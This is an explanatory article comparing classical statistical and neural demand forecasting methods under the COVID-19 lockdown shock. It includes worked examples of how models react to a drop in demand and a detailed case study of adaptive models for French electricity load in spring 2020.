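# Deep learning and classical time series methods for forecasting demand during the COVID-19 shock

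## What the lockdowns did to demand series, and how the two kinds of model react

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of something people will use or buy in the future, such as electricity tomorrow evening or hotel rooms next summer. Forecasters mostly do this with models fitted to past data, which fall into two broad kinds. A classical method is a statistical model with an explicit form and few parameters. A neural forecaster uses a neural network, a flexible function with many weights that a computer adjusts until the outputs match the training data. With either kind, the forecaster assumes that the next few weeks will resemble the last few years.

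In March 2020, demand stopped following its past patterns in much of the world at once. Governments closed offices, shops, schools and factories to slow the spread of COVID-19, and demand for electricity, gas, travel and many goods changed within days. Researchers have since tested both kinds of model on data from that spring and the months after it. They disagree about which kind forecast demand better, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they set up their tests. To explain why, this section describes what changed in the data and calculates how a model reacts to a change that its training data do not contain.

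### What a forecast is for, and what broke

Accurate forecasts matter most for electricity, because storage is still small compared with consumption. Grid operators have to match production to demand all the time, and power stations need notice to adjust their output. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, list uses for forecasts from ten minutes to a few years ahead, including production planning, trading and plant maintenance. They work at EDF, the main French electricity provider, whose leading model normally has an error of about 1%. In the first weeks of the lockdown the error rose to about 5%, and staff had to correct the forecasts by hand. Retailers face similar but lower stakes, since overestimating demand leaves unsold stock and underestimating it leaves empty shelves.

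The lockdowns caused what econometricians call structural breaks, which are lasting, abrupt changes in the process that generates a series, such as a fall in its level or a new daily pattern. According to *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016), a model with the wrong form rarely causes forecast failure by itself, but breaks do, above all location shifts, which are changes in the level around which a series moves. This is because a regression with the wrong form still has errors that average about zero over its training data. The errors stay about the same size as long as the process doesn't change, but after a location shift they all have the same sign.

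The lockdowns shifted the mean level of demand and also changed its daily and weekly pattern, its response to inputs such as temperature, and its variance. These changes need separate treatment because a model can adapt to one and still fail on another.

The widest survey of changes in the level of demand is *Global changes in electricity consumption during COVID-19* by Buechler, Powell and colleagues (2021). They fitted a regression on weather, season and calendar for each country or region, and took the gap between that baseline and actual consumption as the effect of the pandemic. Across 53 countries and regions, consumption fell by an average of 7.6% in April 2020. The fall reached about 26% at the lowest point in Italy and India, while Australia lost some 2% over the spring. Consumption was back within 5% of the baseline before the end of May in 27 of the places, but only in early July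 in another 19, and it was close to normal nearly everywhere by autumn. So a model that had adjusted downwards in April had to adjust upwards again a few weeks later. Some demand series rose instead. Real American food retail sales grew by roughly 10% over the first two years of the pandemic, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *National Trends in Food Retail Sales During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

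A change in the level of demand is easier to model than a change in its daily or weekly pattern. In *Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns*, Narajewski and Ziel (2020) built a model of hourly demand that allowed the break to change the overall level, particular hours of the day, or particular hours of the week, and then simulated the spring with and without these terms. In Italy the morning peak flattened while the evening peak remained, the gap between Saturday and Sunday shrank, and demand rose later on Sunday mornings, which they attributed to people sleeping in. The morning peak also flattened in France, Spain and Poland, while in Germany almost only the level changed. They also found that the change was less abrupt than the word "break" suggests. Closing Italian schools had no visible effect on demand, and the later closure of shops took a couple of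 days to have its full effect.

Lockdowns were difficult for models that use the calendar because they changed the demand curve that goes with each weekday. Obst and colleagues show that the weekday profile in France and Italy came to resemble a Saturday's. According to *Real-time estimation of the short-run impact of COVID-19 on economic activity* (2020), Italian weekday consumption under lockdown was about the same as weekend consumption in 2015–19, and weekend consumption dropped lower still. Taking a flat percentage off the old forecast would leave it too high in the morning and too low in the evening. *Power and the Pandemic* (Buechler, Powell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the global study, compared grid operators' week-ahead forecasts with actual demand in 27 European countries and California. Many of the forecasts were too high, and operators took about three to five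 weeks to correct the error.

The lockdowns also changed how demand responded to inputs such as temperature. Electricity demand is normally lowest in mild weather, around 18.5°C in the Texan data of *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*, and rises as it gets hotter or colder. A load model learns this U-shaped curve from past years, but the curve depends on where people are. In *The Effects of Social Distancing on Electricity Demand Considering Temperature Dependency*, Alkhraijah, Alowaifeer and colleagues (2021) studied Saudi Arabia, where cooling dominates. They found that temperature and demand were more strongly correlated in April and May 2020 than in those months of any of the four previous years, and that in April demand lagged temperature by three hours instead of the usual four to five. They suspect the cause was poorly insulated homes, which heat up faster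 than offices. The lag is better evidence than the correlation, because temperatures also ranged more widely in April 2020 than in the earlier Aprils, and a wider range raises a correlation even if the underlying response is the same. In the United States, Brewer, in *Changes in electricity use following COVID-19 stay-at-home behavior*, found household consumption above its expected baseline, with a peak in July, while commercial and industrial consumption stayed below theirs. Brewer's explanation is home cooling. If that is right, a temperature curve from 2019 would have been wrong in the summer of 2020 even after correcting for the overall level of demand.

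Finally, the lockdowns changed the variance of demand. *Post-script*, Fildes, Kolassa and Ma's update to their review of retail forecasting, describes how shoppers made fewer trips and bought more each time, which made sales lumpier and more variable. Panic buying emptied some shelves, after which recorded sales no longer measured demand. Variation can also shrink. In Saudi Arabia, the average gap between the daily peak and daily low in electricity demand was 4.92 GW in April 2020, compared with 6.00 to 6.79 GW in earlier years. This gap doesn't directly measure how unpredictable demand was, but the drop is a reason not to assume that a crisis makes every series noisier.

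### What each model takes in and what it learns

The simplest classical method is the autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) uses one to forecast hourly electricity load from the load at the same hour on three recent days and on the same weekday in each of the last six weeks. The model learns only a coefficient for each of these values. ARIMA adds past forecast errors as inputs and usually works on differences between successive values. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level, and if needed of the trend and season, and adjusts it by a fixed fraction of each new error. It learns mainly that fraction from the training data.

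Neither method, in its plain form, takes in the weather. A generalized additive model (GAM) does. It is a regression that adds up smooth curves, one for each input:

demand = constant + effect of day type + f₁(time of year) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(yesterday's demand) + … + noise

The fitting procedure estimates the shape of each curve and penalises curvature to keep it smooth. Load forecasters usually fit a separate model for each hour of the day.

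The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the most basic neural forecaster. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed curve. Each layer's outputs feed the next layer, and training adjusts all the weights to reduce the forecast error. The MLP of de Vilmarest and Goude had two hidden layers, of 15 and 10 units, and used the same inputs as their GAM: day type, time of year, a trend, a smoothed temperature and two past loads. The two models differed only in the form of the function. The GAM adds up a separate effect for each input, while the MLP can combine inputs freely, so its forecast for a cold Monday in January can differ from the sum of separate effects for cold, Monday and January.

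Larger networks take in a stretch of the series as a sequence. An LSTM (long short-term memory) processes it one step at a time and carries a set of internal values forward, with learned "gates" that control how much of the old values to keep and how much of the new input to add. A convolutional network slides small filters along the sequence, each of which responds to a local shape such as a morning ramp. N-BEATS is a chain of fully connected blocks. Each block takes in a window of past values and produces a partial forecast and a reconstruction of the part of the window it has accounted for. The next block receives the remainder, and the final forecast is the sum of the partial ones. The original N-BEATS uses only past values of the series. Developers often train these larger networks on many series at once, with one set of weights for all of them.

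In 2020, forecasters' beliefs about the two kinds of model came largely from the M competitions, in which the organisers release a large collection of series and score everyone's forecasts. The M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series from many fields. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network won, the purely machine-learning entries did poorly, and N-BEATS later beat the winning score on the same data. The M5, which closed in June 2020, used daily sales at the American retailer Walmart. Fildes and colleagues report that nearly all its top entries trained one machine-learning model across many series. Most of these were ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks. For individual products in individual stores, the top entry beat exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series. The evidence by 2020 therefore favoured flexible models where a forecaster has many related series,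 and was rather thin elsewhere. Neither data set covers the pandemic, because the M4 ended well before it and the M5's sales data stop in 2016.

### A fall from 100 to 70

Suppose demand has stood at 100 for years, with no trend or seasonality, and then falls to 70 and stays there. Any model that uses only past data will forecast 100 for the first period after the drop and miss by 30. The models' forecasts start to differ in the second period.

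A model that uses only calendar and weather data keeps missing by 30, because a Tuesday at 12°C gives it the same inputs as before the lockdown.

An autoregression that forecasts 50 + 0.5 × (last value) was exactly right at the old level, where 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 100. After the break it forecasts 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 85, so it misses by 15 in the second period and every later one. The constant, 50, is based on the old mean, so it pulls every forecast part of the way back towards 100. It would have to be 35 for the forecast to be right at the new level. In general, an autoregression with coefficient φ keeps missing by (1 − φ) times the shift, so one with φ = 0.9 would miss by only 3. The error grows at longer horizons. Feeding the 85 back in gives a forecast of 92.5 for two periods ahead, and repeating the step gives 96.25 for three. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*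 (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) treats this case, in which the mean that a model returns to has moved.

If demand falls from 100 to 70 and stays there, exponential smoothing with weight 0.3 first misses by 30. It moves its level by 0.3 of each error, so the level drops from 100 to 91 and the next miss is 21. Each later miss is 0.7 times the one before: 14.7, 10.3, 7.2 and so on. After seven updates the miss is about 2.5. A persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, misses by 0 from the second period on.

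An old repair for the autoregression, the intercept correction, adds a recent forecast error to the forecast to put it "back on track", in the words of *Seeing into the Future*. In the example the first error was −30, so the corrected forecast for the second period is 85 − 30 = 55, which is 15 too low. The model's own latest error is then −15, so the corrected forecast for the third period is 85 − 15 = 70, and the forecasts are exact from there on. The corrected forecast equals the last value plus 0.5 times the last change. This removes the constant, and with it the old mean, as differencing does in an ARIMA model. Climate Econometrics' *Forecasting Challenges* (2022) reports that Castle, Doornik and Hendry recommend robust devices of this general sort for the pandemic as well.

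Persistence does well after a break, but other models can be more accurate when there is no break, which is most of the time. If demand stays at a constant mean with independent noise of variance s², a model that has the mean right has error variance s², the lowest possible. Persistence has error variance 2s², because its forecast includes the noise in the last observation and the next observation has noise of its own. Exponential smoothing with weight α has error variance s² × 2/(2 − α), or about 1.18s² when α is 0.3.

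| Model | Miss in periods 1, 2, 3, 4 after the fall | Error variance on a stable series |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar-and-weather model | 30, 30, 30, 30 | s² |
| Autoregression, 50 + 0.5 × last value | 30, 15, 15, 15 | 1.25s² |
| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.3 | 30, 21, 14.7, 10.3 | 1.18s² |
| Persistence | 30, 0, 0, 0 | 2s² |
| Autoregression with intercept correction | 30, −15, 0, 0 | 3.5s² |

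Obst and colleagues write that every adaptive method faces the same trade-off between reacting quickly to change and performing well in stable periods. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Smoothing then has larger errors than persistence just after the break and slightly smaller ones in each quiet period, and their total squared errors are equal after about 42 periods, or six weeks of daily data. On the same series, persistence would score better in a test covering only April 2020, while smoothing could well score better in one covering all of 2020.

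Real demand has complications that mostly make persistence less accurate. When demand follows a weekly pattern, a forecaster cannot simply repeat yesterday. A forecast that repeats the same weekday of last week misses by 30 for seven days before it catches up; repeating the last day of the same type (weekday, Saturday, Sunday) is quicker on weekdays. Persistence can follow a new daily profile because it copies the whole profile, but it cannot respond to a cold front. De Vilmarest and Goude give roughly this account of the pandemic: purely autoregressive methods did not drift but missed the dependence on weather, and models that had learned that dependence from history failed when behaviour changed. Much of the later work tries to adapt to new behaviour while keeping the dependence on weather, for instance by using a Kalman filter to revise a model's coefficients after each observation, or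 through expert aggregation, which shifts weight among several forecasts according to their recent accuracy.

### Where a neural forecaster falls on this scale

How a neural network reacts to the fall from 100 to 70 depends on its design, and it can behave like any of the first four rows of the table.

Most forecasters train a network once and then freeze its weights. This makes it an offline model, meaning that its parameters stay fixed even if it receives new observations as inputs. If its only inputs are calendar and weather, its forecasts remain off by 30, however flexible the network is. The fixed autoregression is also an offline model, but it recovers half of the shift because the last value is among its inputs. A network with recent demand as an input can also recover part of the shift, depending on how strongly it learned to rely on that input in training. It may have learned to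 rely on it only weakly, because in calm years the calendar predicts demand very well and yesterday's value adds little. Retraining every week or every day would make the network an adaptive model, whose parameters change as observations arrive. This takes more computing, and at first there are only a few days of new data to learn from.

The training range also matters, because if demand never fell below 85 in the training data, nothing in training determined what the network should do with a 70. Units with an S-shaped response flatten out for extreme inputs, so the network may return about what it would have returned for 85. The common rectified-linear units continue in a straight line, with a slope that depends on the training data near the edge of the range. A linear autoregression also extrapolates, but anyone can work out from its coefficient what it will do.

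The design choice that matters most here is easy to miss, since papers tend to mention it in a line about preprocessing. It is the normalisation of each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, known as reversible instance normalisation. Older practice was to scale all data with one mean and one standard deviation from the training set. With window normalisation, the model computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the window x that it has just received, feeds (x − μ)/σ to the network, and converts the network's output back at the end:

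forecast = σ × network((x − μ)/σ) + μ

*How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) describes the technique as in use in almost all recent models.

Under this formula, if every value in the window falls by 30, μ also falls by 30 and the network's input doesn't change, so the forecast falls by 30. If every value is multiplied by 0.7, so is the forecast. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, prove that, as a result, the weights on the past values in a network with a single linear layer must sum to one. The whole shift therefore reaches the forecast, whereas only half of it did in the autoregression above, where the weight was 0.5. They prove the same constraint for NLinear, a linear model that subtracts the last value of the window instead of the mean and adds it back afterwards, which is very close to differencing.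 A fair number of modern neural forecasters thus contain, under a different name, the device that classical forecasters adopted to deal with location shifts.

Subtracting the window's mean from the inputs and adding it back to the forecast corrects fully for a drop in demand only once the whole window lies after the break. Suppose demand falls from 100 to 70, the window covers seven periods, and the network always outputs zero, so that the forecast is the window's mean. The forecast misses by 30 in the first period after the drop, then by 25.7 and 21.4, and the error reaches zero in the eighth period. A better network can adjust sooner by using the latest values, but its inputs are unusual during the transition. When the window holds six values at 100 and one at 70, the last value is 2.3 standard deviations below the window's mean, and training data from calm years contain few such windows.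 With hourly data, a window of 168 hours takes one week to lie entirely after the break, and a window of 504 hours takes three.

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, measured how much the technique contributes by training the same transformer, PatchTST, with different kinds of normalisation on benchmark data. On household-type electricity series, forecasting a day ahead from a week of input, the mean squared error was 23.55 with one global normalisation and 0.93 with window normalisation. This gap overstates the gain to expect in a lockdown. The series predate the pandemic, and the test used customers that were absent from the training data, so much of the gain presumably came from differences in size between customers. On road traffic, where the distributions hardly differed between training and test, window normalisation raised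 the error from 6.51 to 7.30.

Normalizing each input window removes differences in mean and scale between windows, but it doesn't correct for changes in the relationship between a window and what follows it. Of the four changes in 2020, it therefore handles the change in level and a proportional change in spread. If the rise in demand from Sunday to Monday changes, or a hot afternoon adds more load than before, a network with frozen weights still applies the old relationship. Discarding the level may also lose useful information, for example if very low demand tends to come before a rebound.

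### Scoring the forecasts

Studies of the pandemic report three error measures. With yₜ for actual demand, ŷₜ for the forecast and n for the number of forecasts, they are:

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ|
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)²]
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100/n) Σ |(yₜ − ŷₜ)/yₜ|

MAE and RMSE are in the units of demand, and RMSE gives large misses more weight. In the example, exponential smoothing has an MAE of 19.0, an RMSE of 20.4 and a MAPE of 27.1% over the first four periods.

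When demand collapses, MAPE rises even if forecast errors stay the same size, because it divides each error by actual demand. An error of 3 units is 3% of a demand of 100 but 4.3% of a demand of 70. A rise in MAPE in April 2020 therefore mixes worse forecasting with a smaller denominator. MAPE also penalizes high forecasts more than low ones. Forecasting 100 when demand is 70 gives an error of 43%, while forecasting 70 when demand is 100 gives 30%. For a given error in units, MAPE grows without limit as demand approaches zero, and it is undefined at zero.

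The length of the test period can change which model scores better under any of these measures. In the example, the autoregression has a slightly lower MAE than exponential smoothing over four periods (18.75 against 19.0) but a much higher one over eight (16.9 against 11.8).

### What a fair test needs

A comparison between an LSTM and an ARIMA model is evidence about neural networks only if both models had the same information. Suppose a study reports that an LSTM had half the error of an ARIMA model during the lockdown. If the LSTM received temperature, mobility data or an indicator for lockdown days and the ARIMA model received only past demand, the study has measured the value of those inputs. The comparison must also account for when the inputs became available. An ex ante forecast uses only information available when it is issued, so a model that uses the actual temperature of the day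 it predicts has an advantage that no operator could have had.

A fair comparison also requires updating both models equally often. Exponential smoothing revises its level after every observation, while a frozen network revises nothing, and the worked example shows how large an effect this difference alone can have. A study can refit both models every day or freeze both, but if it refits only one, it mostly measures the effect of refitting.

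The end date of the training data is just as important, and a reader needs to know whether it falls before or after March 2020. A model trained up to December 2019 is tested on the break without any lockdown data in its training set, while one trained up to June 2020 has that data and is tested on the recovery. The worst case is a random split of days into training and test sets. It can put the Tuesday and Thursday of the same April week in different sets, so the model only has to fill gaps between days it was trained on.

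Tuning is harder to equalise. If a researcher tries hundreds of network configurations but runs an ARIMA routine on its default settings, the results partly reflect the difference in effort. Even with equal effort, the choice of tuning period matters. A calm year favours models that adapt slowly, because the best smoothing weight on a stable series is close to zero, so even careful tuning on 2019 picks a model that does badly in April 2020. De Vilmarest and Goude call the choice of the validation period the critical issue in unstable times.

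To avoid reading too much into a ranking, a comparison also needs a persistence benchmark and enough series or days for a significance test. After a break, both the network and the classical model may do worse than repeating the last comparable day, which readers can't see unless the benchmark is in the table. The significance test usually checks whether the average difference between two models' errors is large relative to its uncertainty. Thirty daily forecasts don't provide thirty independent observations, because errors after a break run in the same direction for days. If the difference between the two models' errors on one day has a correlation of 0.7 with the difference on the next, thirty days carry about as much information as five independent ones. Forecasting every half-hour instead of once a day adds very little evidence, and several regions under the same national lockdown are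 not separate experiments either.

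## French electricity in spring 2020: fixed and adaptive statistical models

The French study by Obst and colleagues comes close to isolating the value of updating a model after a break. They took the kind of GAM that EDF uses, left one copy fixed, and updated other copies in several ways on the same data. None of their models is a neural network, so the study can't rank deep learning against classical methods, but it reports the errors that a neural forecaster would have had to beat.

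### The series and the two fixed models

The data are France's national electricity load, recorded every half-hour from January 2012 to 7 June 2020. Obst and colleagues fitted their models on the data up to the end of August 2019 and tested them on three later periods. They used the first, from September 2019 to 15 March 2020, to test each method in normal times. The second, from 16 March to 15 April, covers the first month of lockdown, when consumption was changing fast, and the third, from 16 April to 7 June, covers the following weeks, when it had steadied. The lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March, but they counted it from 16 March because people's behaviour had already changed.

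Their GAM is really 48 models, one for each half-hour of the day. Each has the form

load = a(day type, clock) + b(day type) × load yesterday + c × load a week ago + f₁(date) + f₂(time of year) + f₃(date, temperature) + f₄(T95) + f₅(T99) + f₆(T99 min, T99 max) + noise

"Clock" means summer or winter time, and T95 and T99 are smoothed temperatures, which lag behind the weather as the temperature inside a building does. The model starts from a typical level for the day of the week, adds a share of yesterday's load and of last week's, and corrects for trend, season and weather. Each curve f is a weighted sum of simple fixed curves called splines, and the fitting procedure estimates the weights.

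This GAM had a MAPE of 1.39% before the lockdown, 4.83% in the first month of lockdown and 3.12% in the weeks after. It kept overestimating demand even though the previous day's load was one of its inputs, because the coefficient b on that load differs by day of the week. The model had learned from pre-2020 data how load normally changes from one day to the next, including a large rise from Sunday to Monday. Under lockdown, every day's load looked more like a Saturday's, and that rise shrank.

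An ARIMA model, which uses only past load, had errors of 4.10%, 5.44% and 5.59% in the same periods. Its percentage error grew by a third when the lockdown came, while the GAM's grew three and a half times. ARIMA's RMSE fell slightly, from 3,341 to 3,248 MW, while the GAM's rose from 1,085 to 2,961 MW. ARIMA lost little accuracy because it had not learned the relationships that the lockdown disturbed. It starts from recent load, so its forecasts fell with demand. But its forecasts could not account for a coming cold day in 2019 or 2020, and they were less accurate than the GAM's even at the height of the disruption.

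ARIMA's steadiness is probably also partly due to the season. The test before the lockdown ran through autumn and winter, when electric heating makes French demand swing with the weather and a model without temperature data does worst. These swings shrink in spring, which would have lowered ARIMA's error in an ordinary year and may hide part of the lockdown's effect on its accuracy. A test on March and April 2019 would have separated the two effects, but those months were in the training data. The MAPE still rose because the load was lower.

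Obst and colleagues also combined the GAM with an ARIMA model that forecasts the GAM's next error from its recent errors. This works like an intercept correction, and it lowered the error in the first month from 4.83% to 4.28%. The improvement was small, presumably because the ARIMA model's estimate of how long the GAM's errors persist came from years when they were small and short-lived.

### Rescaling the effects: exponential forgetting and the Kalman filter

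A GAM of this size has far too many spline weights to estimate again from a few days of lockdown. Obst and colleagues therefore froze the shape of every effect and let only its size change. They standardised each of the nine effects in the formula and forecast with

ŷ = θ₀ + θ₁ × effect₁ + … + θ₉ × effect₉

which leaves ten numbers to update each day. The price is that a temperature curve, say, can become steeper or flatter but can't bend in a new place.

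Exponential forgetting is the simplest way to update the θ's. Each day the forecaster chooses the values that minimize the sum of squared errors over all past days, weighting each day by e^(−μ × age in days). If μ is 0.01, a day from 100 days ago counts 37% as much as today, and a day from a year ago counts under 3%. The result depends heavily on μ, and Obst and colleagues chose the value that forecast best in the last year of the training data, a calm year. The method's error was 3.94% in the first month and 1.97% afterwards, so it did better than the fixed GAM but adjusted slowly.

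Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, applied exponential forgetting to a weighted combination of several models' forecasts of French daily load. The best memory length was about 1,000 days before the lockdown and about 44 days during it, so a length chosen using data from a calm year can be far too long during a shock.

The Kalman filter replaces the single forgetting rate with a running estimate of how uncertain each coefficient is. It assumes that the load is θₜᵀf(xₜ) plus noise of variance σ², where f(xₜ) is the list of effects on day t, and that the true θ takes a small random step each day with covariance Q. The filter carries two things forward, the current estimate θ̂ₜ and a matrix Pₜ that measures the uncertainty about it. The prediction is

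ŷₜ = θ̂ₜᵀ f(xₜ), with variance σ² + f(xₜ)ᵀ Pₜ f(xₜ)

and once the actual load yₜ is known, the update is

θ̂ₜ₊₁ = θ̂ₜ + Pₜ f(xₜ) / (f(xₜ)ᵀ Pₜ f(xₜ) + σ²) × (yₜ − ŷₜ)

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ − Pₜ f(xₜ) f(xₜ)ᵀ Pₜ / (f(xₜ)ᵀ Pₜ f(xₜ) + σ²) + Q

The fraction in the first update equation determines how much the coefficients change for a given error. It is large when P is large compared with the noise, so uncertain coefficients change most. The second equation reduces the uncertainty after every observation, then adds Q because the true coefficients may have changed since the previous day.

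How quickly the filter adapts depends on Q. With Q = 0, the "static" setting, the filter treats the coefficients as constant and weighs all past days equally. By March 2020 it had some 3,000 days of data, so each new day barely changed the coefficients, and its error of 4.81% in the first month was almost the same as the fixed GAM's. For the "dynamic" setting, Obst and colleagues searched for the Q that maximized the likelihood of the training data. Even with only diagonal matrices and 31 candidate values for each entry, there were about 8 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, so they started from zero and changed one entry at a time, always choosing the change that increased the likelihood most. The dynamic filter's error in the first month was lower, at 3.66%, but its Q was still estimated from years without a lockdown.

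They therefore accounted for the break by replacing Q with the identity matrix, which is far larger, for one step at the start of the lockdown, and then restoring the old value. In the earlier example of a fall from 100 to 70, with the constant as the only effect and P measured in units of σ², P is about 1/3,000 after 3,000 stable days. Each error then changes the constant by about 1/3,000 of the error, and with Q = 0 the forecast still misses by 29.9 after a week. Adding 1 to P at the break makes the first correction one half of the error, the next one third, then one quarter. The misses are 30, 15, 10 and 7.5, and after seven updates 3.75. In effect, the filter discards all but one day's worth of its old data. With ten coefficients the corrections are less simple, because each day's single error must be divided among all of them.

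With the extra variance, the dynamic filter's MAPE was 2.73% in the first month and 1.62% in the later weeks. The static filter with the same extra variance had MAPEs of 2.79% and 1.59%, so the elaborate search for Q made almost no difference once the filter included the break.

### Fine-tuning, and a week's notice from Italy

Obst and colleagues also tried adjusting all the spline weights instead of ten multipliers, using fine-tuning, a standard technique for neural networks. Each day they started from the weights learned before the lockdown, computed the squared error over the lockdown days so far, and moved the weights a small step in the direction that reduced this error fastest. They stopped after 50 to 100 such steps. Stopping early makes the method usable with so little data because the weights stay near their old values instead of fitting a handful of days exactly.

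Fine-tuning had errors of 2.78% and 1.80%, close to the Kalman filter with a break. Although it had more freedom to adjust the model, only the coefficients on past load changed noticeably. Those for working days fell, Monday's the most, while Saturday's rose because demand on Fridays was now so low that the usual drop into the weekend had disappeared. Scale may partly explain why the other coefficients changed so little. If past load enters the model in megawatts, its values are in the tens of thousands, so a gradient step has much more effect through its coefficients than through the spline terms.

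None of these methods can help on the first day, when there is no lockdown data to learn from. But Italy had locked down on 9 March, a week before France. Obst and colleagues fitted a similar GAM to Italian data from 2015 to 2019, fine-tuned it on the days since 28 February, and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They then applied the changes to the French model:

new French coefficients = old French coefficients + ρ × change in the Italian coefficients

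where ρ is the ratio of French to Italian consumption. They left the time-of-year curve alone, as it is particular to each country.

Over 16 and 17 March, this model had an RMSE of 1,984 MW, against 3,005 for the fixed GAM and 2,674 for the Kalman filter with a break. This was a large improvement at the time when forecasters had the least information. Its error was 4.11% over the whole first month but 6.09% in the later weeks, about twice that of the fixed GAM, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. The scaling by ρ may have made this worse. Scaling suits a coefficient measured in megawatts, but the coefficient on yesterday's load is a ratio and needs no conversion between countries, so multiplying it by a ρ above one exaggerates the Italian change.

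Adding fine-tuning on French data as it came in corrected the drift, with errors of 2.81% and 1.72%. These are nearly the same as the errors for fine-tuning without Italian data, so the Italian data did little more than let the model adapt a few days earlier.

### Expert aggregation and the Saturday forecast

By now there were eleven forecasts, and the best one changed from week to week. Obst and colleagues mixed them by expert aggregation, with an algorithm called ML-Poly, from Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*. It keeps a running score for each forecast, or "expert", called the regret: the total loss of the mixture so far minus the total loss of that expert. A positive regret means that the forecaster would have done better to follow the expert than the mixture. The weights are then

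weight of expert k ∝ ηₖ × max(Rₖ, 0), with ηₖ = 1 / (1 + sum of squared past differences between the mixture's loss and the expert's)

An expert with negative regret gets no weight, and one whose loss has differed a lot from the mixture's gets a smaller multiplier η. Since η depends only on past losses, no tuning is needed. Gaillard and colleagues prove that the mixture's total loss exceeds the best single expert's by at most a term that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess goes to zero. The proof assumes nothing about how the data are generated, so it covers series with breaks.

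Obst and colleagues added a twelfth forecast to the eleven, from the fixed GAM with every day coded as a Saturday, because load curves during the lockdown resembled Saturday's. Six of the twelve forecasts, including this one, made sense only under lockdown. They joined the mixture when the lockdown began, with a weight of 1/12 each, and the older six shared the remaining half of the weight.

| Method | 1 Sept. – 15 March | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
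|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.10%, 3,341 MW | 5.44%, 3,248 MW | 5.59%, 3,135 MW |
| Fixed GAM | 1.39%, 1,085 MW | 4.83%, 2,961 MW | 3.12%, 1,753 MW |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26%, 982 MW | 3.94%, 2,521 MW | 1.97%, 1,029 MW |
| Kalman, dynamic | 1.26%, 979 MW | 3.66%, 2,351 MW | 1.89%, 1,002 MW |
| Kalman, dynamic with break | – | 2.73%, 1,902 MW | 1.62%, 854 MW |
| Fine-tuned GAM | – | 2.78%, 1,917 MW | 1.80%, 938 MW |
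| GAM with Italian changes | – | 4.11%, 2,364 MW | 6.09%, 2,713 MW |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33%, 6,425 MW | 6.09%, 3,970 MW | 8.40%, 4,616 MW |
| Aggregation without Saturday | 1.28%, 1,005 MW | 3.01%, 2,014 MW | 1.44%, 745 MW |
| Aggregation with Saturday | 1.28%, 1,005 MW | 2.54%, 1,636 MW | 1.49%, 766 MW |

(Each cell gives MAPE and RMSE.)

The Saturday forecast was the worst of all in the first month, with an error of 6.09%, but including it cut the error of the mixture from 3.01% to 2.54%, and the RMSE by almost a fifth. It helped because it was too low, while the other forecasts tended to be too high. An average with positive weights can't fall below the lowest forecast in it, so without the Saturday forecast the mixture was worse than the best Kalman filter. For example, if demand is 70 and a good adaptive model forecasts 73 while the Saturday model forecasts 62, a mixture with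 3/11 of its weight on the Saturday model gives exactly 70.

ML-Poly can find such a combination if it scores experts by whether they would have moved the mixture towards actual demand. For squared errors, Wang and colleagues write the daily addition to an expert's regret as 2 × (mixture − actual) × (mixture − expert), and Obst and colleagues describe their weights as following a gradient in a similar way. If the mixture forecasts 75 when demand is 70, the model at 73 scores 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 and the Saturday model, at 62, scores 2 × 5 × 13 = 130, although its error is larger. In the French data, the Saturday forecast received a large weight immediately. Its weight shrank as the adaptive models lost their upward bias, and in the later weeks the mixture's error was slightly lower without it (1.44% against 1.49%).

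Obst and colleagues write in their introduction that the adaptive methods are nearly as accurate as forecasts were before the pandemic. This is true of the later weeks, when the full mixture had an error of 1.49%, compared with 1.28% in normal times, but in the first month its error was twice the normal level. The differences between the methods are probably not due to chance, at least on this series. In slides from 2021, Obst and colleagues report that the Kalman and fine-tuned models were significantly better than exponential forgetting in Diebold-Mariano tests, and the mixture significantly better still. They also report that adding road traffic data as an input improved the forecasts by only about 1% during the lockdown and had no consistent effect afterwards.

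### Temperatures, dates and missing networks

All the models with a temperature input received the temperature that Météo-France later recorded, not a forecast. Obst and colleagues did this so that others could reproduce the results from open data and so that weather errors would not blur the comparison. This is sensible for comparing GAMs with each other, but it gives them all an advantage over ARIMA and makes them look more accurate than they would have been in operation. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) gives some idea of how much weather forecasts affect the error. It reports results for an adaptive GAM run on French load with real weather forecasts in 2023 and 2024, after the energy crisis had changed demand again. Depending on the weather provider, the day-ahead RMSE was 1,112 to 1,251 MW in 2023 and 1,000 to 1,072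 MW in 2024, and averaging over three providers lowered it to about 1,090 and 960 MW. Differences of this size could easily reverse the 15 MW gap between the Kalman filter and fine-tuning in the first month of lockdown, but they are much too small to close the gap of more than 1,000 MW between either of these and the fixed GAM.

A more serious concern is that a person had to tell the two best Kalman filters when to discard their history. This was reasonable in March 2020 because the government announced the lockdown, although choosing 16 March as the date took some hindsight. People also designed the Saturday expert after looking at lockdown demand curves, though the Italian curves were available a week earlier. For an unannounced break, a forecaster would have had to rely on the dynamic filter, with its 3.66% error, or on a mixture without the specialised experts.

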